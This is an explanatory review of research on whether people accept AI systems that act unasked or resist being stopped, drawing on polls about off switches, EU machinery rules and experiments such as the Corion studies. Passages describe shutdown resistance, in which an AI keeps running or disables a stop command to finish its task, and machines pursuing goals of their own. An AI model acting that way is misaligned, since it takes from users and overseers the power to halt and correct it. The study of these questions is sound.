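# Human acceptance of AI systems that act without orders or resist interruption

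## What it means to act without orders and to resist interruption

Some machines begin work that nobody ordered, and some keep running when a person tries to stop them. Researchers who study human acceptance of such systems ask whether people are willing to have, use or permit them, and what affects that willingness. Most of the evidence comes from opinion polls, experiments in psychology and human-robot interaction, and observation of products in use. AI safety researchers and lawmakers work on the related problem of ensuring that a person can interrupt a machine.

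The subject has become pressing because AI agents, programs in which a language model plans and carries out steps with software tools, now work for long stretches with little supervision. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) covers agents that run with no set end and choose when to act, and *Long-horizon agents and durable execution* covers tasks that last days or weeks. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), OpenAI reports that agents complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours.

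The subject involves two independent questions: who starts a machine's activity and sets its goal, and who can stop it. For example, a person starts a toaster by pushing the lever, while smoke sets off a smoke alarm. Some models of each have a cancel button and others do not.

Safety law for ordinary machines already distinguishes acting without orders from resisting interruption. Under the European Union's Machinery Regulation, a machine may normally start only when a person deliberately operates a control made for that purpose, but a machine in automatic mode may start without anyone's intervention if this creates no hazard. The stop control must take priority over the start controls, and the emergency stop must work in every operating mode, including automatic mode.

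### Four combinations

| | A person can stop it | A person cannot readily stop it |
|---|---|---|
| **A person starts it and sets the goal** | A coding agent fixes a bug that a programmer assigned to it, and halts when the programmer presses stop | A web-browsing agent carries out an ordered booking and gives the user no easy way to step in before the end |
| **The machine starts the activity or sets the goal** | A home system guesses that everyone is out and turns down the heating; a resident turns it up again | A machine pursues a goal of its own and defeats attempts to switch it off |

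The browsing agent in the table has real counterparts. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents as they stood at the end of 2025. With two of them, Browser Use's agent and Perplexity's Comet, a user who has sent a request cannot easily intervene until the agent finishes.

To act without orders is to start a task, or choose a goal, that no person asked for at that time. The heating system in the example fits this definition because nobody asked for less heat that afternoon. The case is not clear-cut, though, since somebody bought the system and somebody at the manufacturer decided that it should save energy. Business software raises the same difficulty. Staufer and colleagues found six products whose agents, once deployed, start when something happens, such as an email arriving or a database changing, and then work without any human involvement.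 An employee may have set up the trigger months earlier. How old an instruction can be before the act no longer counts as ordered is a matter of degree, and survey respondents may well draw the line in different places.

Machines that follow their own goals and cannot be stopped exist mostly in fiction, although AI models in tests and some agents in use have shown parts of this behaviour. Experimenters who want to know how people would react to the full behaviour have to describe it or stage it.

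Descriptions of AI systems can easily combine acting without orders with resisting interruption. If a pollster asks about an AI that has its own goals and that nobody can switch off, a hostile answer does not show whether people object to the goals, the lack of an off switch, or only the combination. To find out, a researcher has to vary one and hold the other fixed.

### Weak and strong autonomy

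Researchers use the word "autonomy" for several properties. Kim, Anthis and Sebo (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human-Robot Interaction*, reviewed 500 papers and found a stated or implied definition in 235. In 178 of those, autonomy meant that the robot ran without a human operator. In only three did it mean the robot's own pursuit of a goal. Kim and colleagues plot these two properties on separate axes. A remote-controlled robot scores low on both, while a robot that wanders at random runs without an operator but pursues no goal. Neither axis measures whether a person can stop the robot. They single out the ability to disregard human commands as important, but only one paper in their review used it.

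Findings can look contradictory when "autonomy" has different meanings. Kim and colleagues cite one study in which more autonomy raised people's trust in a robot and another in which it lowered trust. In the first, autonomy apparently meant less human intervention, while in the second it apparently meant greater cognitive ability.

Philosophers make a different distinction, between choosing the means to a goal and choosing the goal itself. Totschnig (2019), in *Fully autonomous AI*, observes that engineers call a self-driving car autonomous because it selects its own manoeuvres, although its goal of driving safely and efficiently from one place to another is fixed. In philosophy, autonomy usually means the stronger capacity to decide one's own goal or principle of action, which Kant described as giving oneself the law. Yamada (2025), in *Constitutive Components for Human-Like Autonomous Artificial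 Intelligence*, uses "weak autonomy" for the capacity to choose the means to a goal that someone else set, and "strong autonomy" for the capacity to set or change the goal as well.

Researchers disagree about whether a machine could have strong autonomy. According to Totschnig, the predominant view is that an artificial agent could not rationally change its final goal, because the change would be a loss by the standard of its present goal. Totschnig replies that this view rests on doubtful assumptions about what goals are, and that a machine with a general understanding of the world and of itself might revise its goal as it develops. Totschnig claims only that this is possible in principle, not that anyone could build such a machine at the time of writing. Yamada sees an obstacle in reinforcement learning, a current method in which a system learns by trial and error to collect a reward, because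 human designers normally define that reward. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, a computer scientist's commentary on Totschnig, adds that the fixed quantity a program maximises often differs from a goal in the everyday sense. A program may keep maximising the same quantity while its activity changes a good deal, so an onlooker could reasonably disagree with the programmer about whether the goal has changed.

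There is a wide middle ground between the two kinds of autonomy. In *Acceptable Misalignment*, van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026) start below it, with systems that are merely automated, such as a driverless underground train that executes a predetermined sequence. Next come systems that work out their own strategy for an assigned task, then systems that generate sub-goals along the way, and then robots told only to learn as much as they can, which discover their own goals by following signals such as novelty or surprise. The researchers consider this last ability far from what most applied robots need, and they set aside the choice of final goals as a mark of full, human autonomy.

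Sub-goals matter most for everyday products. An agent ordered to speed up a website may adopt the sub-goal of deleting old photographs. Nobody ordered the deletion, but the final goal is still the user's, so the agent has acted without orders but has only weak autonomy. The same is true of the heating system. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) call this property proactivity, meaning the amount of goal-directed behaviour a system can take without a user directly specifying it.

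"Fully autonomous" is an even less reliable label. Totschnig uses it to mean able to choose one's own goal, and *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous (2025)* likewise favours a three-level scheme that allows for an agent with its own objectives. Mitchell and colleagues apply it to systems that write and run their own code beyond predefined limits. The one-line program they use to illustrate that level still starts from a user's request, so the system could be only weakly autonomous by Totschnig's standard. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents (2025)* ranks agents by the role left to the user. At the highest of its five levels, the user is an observer who can read the activity logs and still stop the agent with an emergency off switch, but cannot otherwise be involved.

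### Why a machine may fail to stop

Interruption means a person halts, pauses or switches off a running system. A system is interruptible if a person can do this and the system does nothing to prevent it. When a system keeps running after someone tries to stop it, the cause may be mundane.

A machine may have no stop control. Staufer and colleagues found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents they studied. Four others, Alibaba MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n, had no documented stop option although they carry out tasks autonomously. These figures come from public documents, not product trials, so undocumented controls may exist. Some business platforms have controls that are too coarse, allowing the customer to halt every agent or withdraw the deployment but not to halt one agent alone.

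Stopping may also be dangerous, so a delay that makes the stop safer is part of stopping properly. A car that cuts its engine in the fast lane when told to stop endangers its passengers. The Machinery Regulation requires an emergency stop to act as quickly as possible without creating additional risks, and exempts machines in which such a stop would not lessen the risk. It also requires some protective guards to stay locked until the danger has passed, so that a person cannot reach moving parts as they slow to a stop. Similarly, the European Commission's *Article 14*, the human oversight provision of the EU's AI Act, requires the stop button for a high-risk AI system to bring it to a halt in a safe state.

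A machine may object and still comply. If a robot pleads to stay on but its switch works, the person still decides. The pleading can persuade the person to leave the robot running, but this influences the choice without blocking it.

Finally, a machine may work against an attempt to stop it, for instance by disabling the stop command or by stalling until its task is done. Only this is resistance to interruption. Researchers who observe it in AI models call it shutdown resistance. A system can resist without any wish to survive, because it cannot finish its task if it is off. The formal case for interruptibility starts from that fact.

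When a user clicks "stop" and the agent carries on, the button may not be working, the agent may be winding down in an orderly way, or it may be actively resisting. These cases can look alike from the outside, so the user needs a record of what the agent did after the click to tell them apart.

### Acceptance, trust and tolerance

Acceptance is the willingness to have, use or permit a system, while trust is the expectation that it will do well. They often go together, but a patient can expect a surgical robot to operate flawlessly and still insist on a human surgeon, and a driver can rely on a navigation app every day while expecting it to be wrong sometimes. Tolerance is weaker than acceptance. It means putting up with a system one would rather not have, as an office worker does with software the employer chose.

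These differences matter for machines that act on their own initiative because people may object to them for reasons other than performance. A resident may agree that the heating system was right to turn the heat down but resent that it did so unasked. A questionnaire about trust would miss that resentment. One likely source of it is what psychologists call reactance, the urge to restore a freedom that someone or something seems to be taking away. A machine can provoke reactance by starting unasked, which pre-empts a choice, or by continuing when told to stop, which removes the choice to end the activity. A resident who turns the heating back up despite not being cold may be showing reactance, as may a person who rejects good advice because they didn't ask for it.

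### How researchers measure acceptance

The most common measure is a rating scale, on which participants mark how acceptable, pleasant or threatening a machine seems. Ratings are cheap to collect and easy to compare, but many participants rate machines they have never encountered, and giving a rating doesn't commit them to any action.

Stated intentions, meaning what people say they would use, buy or delegate, are a step closer to conduct. *You Shall Not Pass! (2026)* coded 1,535 responses from 448 software developers by the highest level of AI autonomy the developer would accept for a given kind of work, from no AI involvement to full automation. Most participants would let AI produce work but not make the decisions. Such answers may not match what developers do under a deadline, when they may approve whatever the agent proposes.

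Measuring behaviour avoids that gap. Researchers can record whether people keep a feature switched on, how often they override a machine (cancel or replace what it is doing), or how long they hesitate before switching off a robot. But the reasons for the behaviour are harder to determine. People may keep using a feature because they are enthusiastic about it, because they merely tolerate it, or because they do not know where the setting is. They may hesitate at an off switch out of sympathy or confusion.

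Support for policies, such as a law requiring off switches, measures what people would let others build or use. It may not reflect their own willingness to use a product, because a person can favour strict rules and still use the product happily. Poll questions also seldom mention a rule's drawbacks.

Much of the experimental evidence comes from vignette experiments, in which researchers randomly assign participants to read different versions of a short description and then ask them all the same questions. For example, an assistant might wait for instructions in one version and start by itself in another, with every other detail the same. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so if their answers differ by more than chance would produce, the changed detail is the likely cause. These experiments measure reactions to a text, which may differ from reactions to a real machine in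 the home.

Studies of this kind often report the result as an effect size, d, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual answers spread). For example, if one group rates an assistant 5 out of 7 on average, the other rates it 4, and the standard deviation is 2, then d is 0.5.

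## Opinion polls on off switches and human control

Large majorities of Americans want the most powerful AI systems to have an off switch. The most direct evidence is the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI policy, surveyed 1,007 likely US voters on 10 and 11 June 2026, with a margin of error of 4.2 percentage points. Given the options agree, disagree and not sure, 86% agreed and 6% disagreed that "There should be a guaranteed 'off switch' for the most powerful AI systems". Agreement was similar among Democrats (88%) and Republicans (83%) but lower among voters under 35 (74%).

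Two other statements had the same format. On the first, 82% agreed that AI companies should not build systems smarter than humans "until they can demonstrate they can control them". On the second, 84% agreed that there is a serious risk of losing control of AI as it grows more powerful and that Congress should ensure this risk is addressed. The second statement combines two claims, so someone who doubts the risk but still wants Congress to look into it cannot answer accurately.

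All three statements are about whether people can stop or control a machine, not whether it may start work unasked. A voter who wants an off switch may be happy for the system to act on its own initiative until someone turns it off.

### Control in other American polls

The AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago, asked 2,140 adults what the US government should prioritise in its approach to AI. The survey ran from 24 to 28 September 2026 and had a margin of error of 2.9 points (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). About 8 in 10 respondents said it was extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). About as many said the same of protecting workers, but only about half said it of promoting innovation,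 and slightly fewer of competing with China. Respondents could have rated every goal highly, so these differences suggest that they were not simply approving whatever they read. However, "human control" is vaguer than an off switch. It could mean that a person approves each decision, that a company can withdraw a product, or that the government can overrule the company.

The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. When asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so. The Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, also found that voters lean towards seeing economic disruption as a bigger worry than loss of human control. Most Americans do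 worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a report on a September 2026 poll, but this doesn't seem to be their main fear. An off switch could also help against misuse, provided that the person misusing the system doesn't control the switch.

In July and August 2026, Rutgers University researchers asked 5,154 adults how much authority AI should have over decisions about hiring, loans, college admission, parole and priority for a medical procedure. For each decision, fewer than one in ten respondents would let AI make the final call without human supervision, and between 45% and 54% would not allow AI at all, according to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*. More would accept AI as an assistant, with 34% supporting this role in hiring and 26% in parole decisions.

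The longest series comes from the Sentience Institute, a research organisation that has repeated a national survey since 2021. Support for banning the development of sentient AI, meaning AI that can have experiences, was 58% in 2021, 62% in 2023 and 66% in 2024, according to *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026). The team excludes people who chose "no opinion" when it calculates agreement. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) gives a different figure for 2023, 69%, so the steady rise may partly depend on which figures are compared. It also reports that 63% supported a ban on smarter-than-human AI. Opposition to sentient AI is only loosely related to control, since a sentient machine might be easy to switch off and a non-sentient one might resist.

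### Polls in Britain

In a YouGov poll of 2,344 British adults, 60% favoured banning the development of smarter-than-human AI, and 87% backed laws requiring developers to prove their systems are safe before release. Perrigo reported the poll for TIME in *Brits Want to Ban 'Smarter Than Human' AI* (2025), and Slashdot repeated the figures in *Most Britons Back Ban on 'Smarter-than-Human' AI Models, Poll Shows* (2025).

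*UK Compass* reports on a December 2025 survey of 2,774 adults by Diffusion.Au and CPS Insights. In the survey, 85% supported stronger laws to make AI safe and secure, while 10% supported relying on voluntary industry guidelines. Yet 80% distrusted the UK government's ability to control AI.

Americans are also unsure who should be in charge. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a June survey of 1,690 people, 80% would let the federal government block the release of an AI system found to pose a risk. But when the government and AI companies disagree about safety, only 49% would generally give the government the final say, and 16% would give it to the companies. The AI Policy Institute's statement about an off switch does not raise this issue because it does not specify who would control the switch.

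NatCen, a British social research organisation, found that 65% of adults would be more comfortable with AI if they could appeal its decisions to a human. An appeal is a way to override a decision after it is made, but it doesn't stop the system while it is running.

### How the question affects the answer

Some people tend to agree with a statement whatever it says, a habit survey researchers call acquiescence. A pollster can check for it by showing half the sample the opposite statement, for example that companies should be free to run powerful AI without an off switch. The 86% comes from a single statement in favour of off switches, so acquiescence may have raised it. The order of the questions may have raised it too. In the AI Policy Institute's questionnaire, published as *AI Toplines* (2026), the off-switch statement comes directly after the two about losing control.

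The statement also mentions no drawbacks to an off switch, though a real one might make a system more expensive or cut off a hospital that relies on it. The AI Policy Institute acknowledges that it did not specify how the switch would work. It lists several possible mechanisms, which would disrupt quite different things: restricting access to specialised chips, withdrawing access to a model already in use, and cutting the power or network connection of a data centre.

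Stating a drawback in the question does not always reduce support. In the September Quinnipiac University Poll, 86% favoured making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9% were opposed. But this is a weak test, because many respondents may not see slower development as a drawback. In the AP-NORC survey, 64% thought AI was developing too fast. An earlier Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), from March, described an AI tool that had proved more accurate than humans at reading medical scans. Even so, 81% preferred to rely on a combination of AI and a human, 14% on a human alone and 3% on AI alone. The 14% were apparently willing to give up accuracy, but the 81% may have expected the combination to be the most accurate option and so seen no drawback in involving a human.

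In the AI Policy Institute's forced-choice questions, respondents pick one of two policies, and their answers depend heavily on the alternative offered. Three of the institute's questions involve holding back more powerful AI until someone has shown that it is safe or controllable.

| Question | Share in favour of holding back |
|---|---|
| Agree or disagree: no smarter-than-human AI until companies can demonstrate control | 82% |
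| A temporary ban on more powerful AI, or no regulation | 63% |
| A temporary ban on more powerful AI, or mandatory safety measures | 21% |

Only the first question is limited to systems smarter than humans. The ban is almost identical in the second and third, so the 42-point drop comes from the competing option, which included guardrails to prevent AI from evading human control. People who chose that option may have felt that it gave them what they wanted from the ban. The institute interprets the 63% more as a rejection of having no rules than as a call for prohibition. It did not offer a comparable forced choice about the off switch, so the survey does not show how far the 86% would fall against a rival proposal.

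Across eight questions about federal oversight, support ranged from 59% for national-security testing of advanced models to 78% for mandatory standards over no regulation. The range partly reflects differences between the proposals, but the arguments respondents read probably matter too. The question that produced 59% includes the critics' case that testing could give the government too much influence over private companies and slow American AI development. The one that produced 78% mentions no drawback of regulation, although the institute's report says its central questions present the counterargument. Missing counterarguments can't explain the whole range, since required review beat voluntary review by only 65% to 22% in a question that gave no arguments for either side. Oversight won by at least five to two on all eight questions, so the existence of a majority is much more certain than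 its size.

The institute's campaigning is a reason to look closely at its choice of questions, but not to dismiss the answers. The AI Policy Institute's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* (2026) describes the institute's work as independent research and polling to inform policymakers. The institute also published the full wording of its questions, which makes these comparisons possible. Still, advocates have an incentive to ask about the most appealing proposals, such as the off switch. Engagious (2026), a firm that tested messages about AI risk on voters, recommends a storyline that ends with government measures, including a "kill switch" that companies could use in a crisis. The Future of Life Institute (2025), another campaigning organisation, found that most Americans think expert-level AI should either never be built or be built only after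 confirmation that it can be controlled and made safe. That majority favours caution, but it combines people who would never allow such AI with people who would allow it under control.

### Who answers the poll

A margin of error covers only the chance variation from questioning a sample instead of everyone, not the error that arises if people who take part differ from those who don't. AP-NORC limits this problem by using a probability-based panel, whose organisers select households at random. The AI Policy Institute and the Rutgers researchers used online panels of volunteers and weighted the answers to give more influence to groups underrepresented in the sample.

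Weighting can fail when volunteers are unusual in ways that the weights do not capture. Pauketat and colleagues put the same questions to two American samples in late 2024. One came from Prolific, a website where people are paid to take part in studies, using its "representative sample" option. The other came from panels matched to the census on more characteristics, including education and income. Support for a ban on sentient AI was 57% in the first sample and 66% in the second. Prolific's participants had more experience with AI and were more liberal, but such differences did not reliably explain the gap. A nine-point error in the AI Policy Institute's survey would be more than twice its stated margin, but over three-quarters of voters would still support the off switch. An error of that size could matter a great deal for a result nearer 50%.

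Reader polls lack even these safeguards. *85% Reject an AI Boss* (Meyers, 2026) collects polls from Daily Tech Insider, a technology newsletter. In one poll, 85.4% of respondents said they would not work for an AI boss. In another, 72.8% wanted an AI agent on their work computer only to make suggestions while they clicked the buttons themselves. Meyers notes that the polls are voluntary and represent neither the newsletter's whole audience nor the public. More responses would not fix two other problems: readers who feel strongly are probably more likely to respond, and the question about an AI boss followed a story about an AI store manager that helped fire an employee.

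Meyers notes that the reader poll is close to Quinnipiac's finding in March that 80% of US adults would be unwilling to work under an AI supervisor. The match does not validate the newsletter's method, because we know only from the national poll that the readers were close to the public on this point. The answer options also differed, and 13.4% of the readers chose "maybe", on condition of human oversight and a right of appeal.

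### Wanting a rule and using a product

The polls on off switches mainly measure support for a rule that would bind the makers of powerful AI. What people accept in a product they use can be very different. Although 59% of respondents in the Rutgers survey wanted strict regulation of AI and very few would let it make major decisions alone, 72% had used at least one major AI tool and 27% used AI every day. Among the daily users, 48% were worried about it. Similarly, YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* reports that half of Britons use AI every week despite their concerns, while TechRadar's *It's not just you* cites YouGov data in which 42% of British adults would get rid of generative AI if they could. Some people may only tolerate the AI they use, since 31% of employed adults in the Rutgers survey said their job required them to use it.

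People may also respond differently to a specific question than to a general one. In Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026), respondents were sceptical about AI in war in general, but a plurality supported the US military's use of AI to identify over 2,000 targets in Iran. The specific question also mentioned that the pace would have been impossible without AI, so it is unclear whether the detail or this benefit made the difference.

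A survey of 2,000 British adults by the pollster Censuswide asked a question closer to everyday use, how much control people would give AI agents over their own lives. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA, in *84% британців не готові передавати ШІ-агентам значний контроль* (2026), reports that 34% would give them none. Another 27% found it most acceptable for an agent to prepare an action and wait for approval, while 23% would let it handle routine tasks but keep the more important steps for themselves. Many people who accept agents at all seem to want a say before the agent acts, which an off switch alone would not give them.

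## Experiments that describe a self-directed AI to participants

People who want a say over an AI agent may dislike its initiative or worry that they couldn't stop it. A poll cannot separate these reasons, but an experiment could, by giving each participant one of four descriptions of the same assistant. The assistant would either carry out an instruction or pursue its own goal, and it would either halt when told to or carry on. Comparing the four groups would show how much each trait lowers acceptance, and whether people mind self-chosen goals less when the assistant halts on command.

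No published experiment appears to have used this design. The nearest ones vary how self-directed an AI is but don't tell participants whether anyone could stop it. Others keep the AI's goal the same and vary something else. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), for example, describes a man who hacks hundreds of bank accounts after using an AI whose goal is to fund its own political campaign, and varies how much of the plan the man works out himself. The experiment measured what people see as the cause of the theft, not whether they would accept such an AI.

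### The Corion experiments

*Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 2,702 US adults from Prolific reacted to Corion, a fictional "smart artificial assistant" that does calculations, solves problems, and finds and summarises information. In a pilot study, another 100 people ranked the capacities that make up autonomy. The core set included free will, independence from others and changing one's goals. The public therefore seems to understand "autonomy" as something close to strong autonomy, whereas most robotics papers use the word for running without an operator.

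In Experiment 1, the researchers randomly gave 254 participants one of two lists of seven facts about Corion, with a short example of each fact. In the non-autonomous version, Corion "cannot turn themselves on ever". It was off when a cool breeze changed the room's temperature, and stayed off until there was a new calculation to do. In the autonomous version, Corion "can turn themselves on at any time". When the breeze came, it turned itself on, changed its goal from doing calculations to reading about wind and heat, and kept reading for a long time. The autonomous Corion acts without orders and has strong autonomy.

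Every participant then read the same story about a bad day at work, in which Corion gets the blame for a mistake and has to work overtime while its colleagues stop working. The story may have made both groups sympathize with Corion, so a neutral story might have produced different results.

Participants who read about the autonomous Corion rated its autonomy at 75 out of 100 on average, compared with 12 in the other group. They also saw AI as more harmful (d = 0.28), and agreed more strongly that people should treat AI with respect (d = 0.44) and that considerations of fairness apply to it (d = 0.33). Support for bans on advanced AI did not differ significantly between the groups (d = 0.12). The questions on harm, respect, fairness and bans were about AI in general, with statements such as "Robots/AIs may be harmful to future generations of people". They did not cover whether participants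 would want to have or use Corion.

Experiment 2 followed the same procedure with 256 new participants but varied sentience instead of autonomy. The sentient Corion took intense pleasure in the breeze. Reading about it raised perceived harm (d = 0.32) and support for bans (d = 0.30). It also greatly raised ratings of Corion's autonomy (d = 1.64), although the researchers had changed only facts about sensing and feeling. Participants may therefore have been reacting partly to autonomy they had inferred.

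Experiments 3 and 4 tested this by describing Corion as autonomous, sentient, both or neither. In both experiments, autonomy raised perceived harm and sentience did not. Sentience slightly lowered support for bans in Experiment 3 and had no effect on it in Experiment 4. These results fit the idea that sentience had seemed threatening in Experiment 2 because it suggested autonomy. Pauketat and colleagues also note that ChatGPT had come out by the time of Experiment 3, which may have changed how people react to such descriptions.

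The table shows the effect of autonomy in the three experiments that varied it. The paper reports F statistics for Experiments 3 and 4, so their d values are approximate conversions using d ≈ 2√(F/N), where N is the number of participants. This formula works for two groups of about equal size.

| Effect of autonomy (d) | Experiment 1 (254 people) | Experiment 3 (741 people) | Experiment 4 (1,451 people) |
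|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived harm from AI | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| Respectful treatment of AI | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| Fairness towards AI | 0.33 | 0.14 (not significant) | 0.18 |
| Support for bans | Not significant | Not significant | Not significant |

The effect on perceived harm is consistent in direction but small, and smallest in the largest experiment. A d of 0.11 means that a randomly chosen reader of an autonomous version would see more harm in AI than a randomly chosen reader of a non-autonomous one about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if the text made no difference. The smaller effect could be due to chance, changing attitudes, or the removal of the labels "autonomy" and "sentience" from the materials in Experiment 4.

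The experiments found no effect on support for bans, but they could have missed a small one. People who saw more harm in AI also tended to favour bans, with correlations between 0.45 and 0.58 in the four experiments. If a rise in perceived harm carries over to bans in proportion to that correlation, the 0.11 rise in Experiment 4 would increase support for bans by about 0.06, which is too small to detect reliably with 1,451 participants. The ban questions also matched the story poorly. One asked about AI-enhanced humans and another about sentient AI, and a person could find Corion alarming without having a view on either. Still, the experiments make it unlikely that reading about one self-directed assistant greatly increases support for bans.

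Pauketat and colleagues also combined 42 effect sizes from the four experiments in a meta-analysis. The average effect was d = 0.70 for autonomy and d = 0.90 for sentience. These averages are much higher than most of the numbers in the table because they include ratings of Corion's own mind and autonomy, which the descriptions changed enormously. They are useful for comparing the two traits, but they greatly overstate how much autonomy shifts attitudes to AI.

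### What the Corion text combines and leaves out

Unlike the other version, the autonomous Corion turns itself on, acts independently of people, changes its goal, and keeps up the new activity for a long time. Any of these differences could have produced the reactions. Finding out which would require further versions, such as a Corion that turns itself on but does the calculations it was built for, and one that waits for someone to turn it on and then changes its goal. The first would act without orders but have only weak autonomy. If it caused as much alarm as the autonomous Corion, the likely reason would be that it turns itself on.

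The text also does not vary whether anyone can switch Corion off. In the autonomous example, nobody tries to, and Corion reads for a long time without resisting anything. The non-autonomous example mentions that Corion was turned off, which may have reassured readers. Some readers of the autonomous version may have taken "acts completely independently from others in the world" to mean that nobody could stop Corion. If many did, part of the effect on perceived harm is a reaction to imagined resistance. Telling both groups that Corion has a working off switch would have removed this ambiguity.

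### Robots that can disregard commands

An earlier experiment came closer to testing resistance. In *Can we control it?*, Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck (2017) showed US participants a video of robots performing various tasks. They told one group that the robots were autonomous and "capable of disregarding human commands", and the other that the robots could only follow commands.

The first group saw robots in general as a greater threat than the second group did, both to jobs, resources and safety (which psychologists call realistic threats) and to human identity and uniqueness (identity threats). It also had more negative attitudes to robots and was more opposed to robotics research. In a statistical analysis, both kinds of perceived threat helped to account for the negative attitudes and the opposition, and realistic threats often accounted for more. This analysis is weaker evidence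 about causes than the comparison of the two groups, because the researchers assigned the descriptions at random but not the feelings of threat.

The robots in this experiment were both self-directed and able to disobey, so we cannot tell which trait people minded. Disobedience may explain why these robots raised opposition to research, while Corion's autonomy did not measurably raise support for bans. But Złotowski and colleagues also used a video instead of a text, showed robots instead of a software assistant, asked about research instead of bans, and ran their experiment years before most people had used a chatbot.

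Disregarding commands also covers more than resisting interruption. A robot might ignore an order to stop, or refuse an order to start something dangerous. Participants told only that the robots can disregard commands may picture either case, and might welcome the second.

### Whose interests the AI serves

When an AI works without being asked, people may distrust it because it is independent or because they suspect it works for someone else. *Suspicious of AI?* (Zhao, van Prooijen and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments that varied both factors. The first used ShopWise, a fictional AI that recommends products in a shopping app. ShopWise either needed instructions from users or did not, and it aimed to maximise either users' interests or those of the app's developers. The second used ChatBanker, a chat assistant in a banking app, which either needed information from users to give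 personalised answers or did not. The third used ShopWise again, with 400 participants in the United States and 397 in China.

Zhao and colleagues measured conspiracy beliefs by asking participants to rate their agreement with statements on a scale from 1 (completely disagree) to 7 (completely agree). One statement claimed that governments or corporations gather personal data through ShopWise to control society.

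| Average conspiracy belief | AI needs user input | AI needs none | AI serves users | AI serves the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShopWise, United States | 2.83 | 3.74 | 2.97 | 3.61 |
| ChatBanker, United States | 2.59 | 3.13 | 2.60 | 3.10 |
| ShopWise, United States and China | 2.73 | 3.43 | 2.70 | 3.45 |

The AI's autonomy and whose interests it served both mattered in every experiment, with effects of similar size. The two did not interact significantly overall, so there is no sign that serving users cancels the suspicion caused by autonomy. Participants in China and the United States differed less in their response to autonomy than the researchers had predicted. Whose interests the AI served explained about 14% of the variation in conspiracy beliefs in China, but only about 1% in the United States.

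Even the most suspicious groups in the table averaged below 4, the midpoint of the scale, so autonomy mostly weakened disbelief in the conspiracy statements. The descriptions also implied data collection, because an assistant that gives personalised answers without asking for information must get it some other way. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they conveyed the threat from autonomy through privacy issues. Since the conspiracy statements are partly about surveillance, participants may have been reacting to data collection more than to autonomy.

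Researchers could still adapt this design to study interruption by telling participants whether the AI stops when told to, instead of whether it serves users or the company. That would come close to the missing experiment. The only other change needed would be to the AI's goal, because ShopWise and ChatBanker have only weak autonomy. They choose what to recommend or answer, but the company decides their purpose.

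### A conjoint experiment on moral consideration

In the Corion experiments, autonomy raised moral consideration, meaning concern for how people treat an AI for the AI's own sake. The experiments did not show how autonomy compares with traits other than sentience. *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?* (Ladak, Harris and Anthis, 2024) compared 11 features using a conjoint experiment, in which participants choose repeatedly between two options whose features vary at random. Researchers infer from these choices how much each feature matters to participants.

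The 1,163 US participants each made 13 choices. Each time, they saw a table describing two "artificial beings" by seven of the 11 features, and chose which would be more morally wrong to harm. For example, one being might be highly autonomous, uncooperative and robot-like in appearance, and the other somewhat autonomous, cooperative and without a body. Because the features varied independently, the researchers could estimate how much each one changed the chance that a being was chosen, averaged over all combinations of the others.

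A being that was autonomous "to a great extent" was 10.6 percentage points more likely to be chosen in a comparison than one that was not autonomous at all, and a "somewhat" autonomous being was 6.2 points more likely. Autonomy was among the features with weaker effects. Acting on moral judgements added 23.7 points, expressing emotions 22.1, cooperating with humans 17.6 and having a human-like body 15.9.

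Two of these features bear on interruption. The researchers defined autonomy as behaving "without the need for human control", which leaves open whether humans could take control. Damage avoidance, the extent to which a being tries to avoid being damaged, is closer to resistance. It added 12.2 points, so a being that protects itself gained some sympathy. But one that defied an order to stop would probably also seem uncooperative and lose sympathy as a result. Ladak and colleagues suggest that because people tend to see AI as a threat, they may grant the highest consideration only to AI with good intentions.

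A conjoint experiment measures relative preferences. Someone who thinks it is fine to harm either being still has to pick one, so the results do not show how many people object to harming autonomous machines at all. It is also unclear whether switching a machine off counts as harm. When the researchers asked 20 other people what they understood by "harm", most took it to mean any physical or psychological damage.

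### More threatening and more deserving

Self-direction makes a machine seem both more threatening and more deserving of moral consideration. In the Corion experiments, the same description produced both reactions.

One explanation is that people attribute more of a mind to a machine that directs itself. A machine that can form plans could plan something harmful, and it may also seem more like a being that people can wrong. In *Hazardous machinery*, Dawtry and Callan (2024) found that a label alone can lead people to attribute more of a mind to a machine. They gave 145 people short accident reports that were identical except that some involved an "autonomous robot" and others a "machine". On seven-point scales, participants rated the robots 0.27 points higher on agency (abilities such as self-control and planning) and 0.29 points higher on blame. They blamed the human safety manager equally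 in both cases.

In a second study by Dawtry and Callan, the label again led participants to attribute more agency and blame to the robot, but not more feelings. Corion's autonomy did lead participants to attribute more sentience to it (d = 1.30 in Experiment 1), probably because its description was much richer, portraying an assistant that takes an interest in the wind and suffers under an unfair boss. The idea of a machine that makes its own choices may be enough to make people feel threatened, while their sympathy may depend more on how the story portrays the machine.

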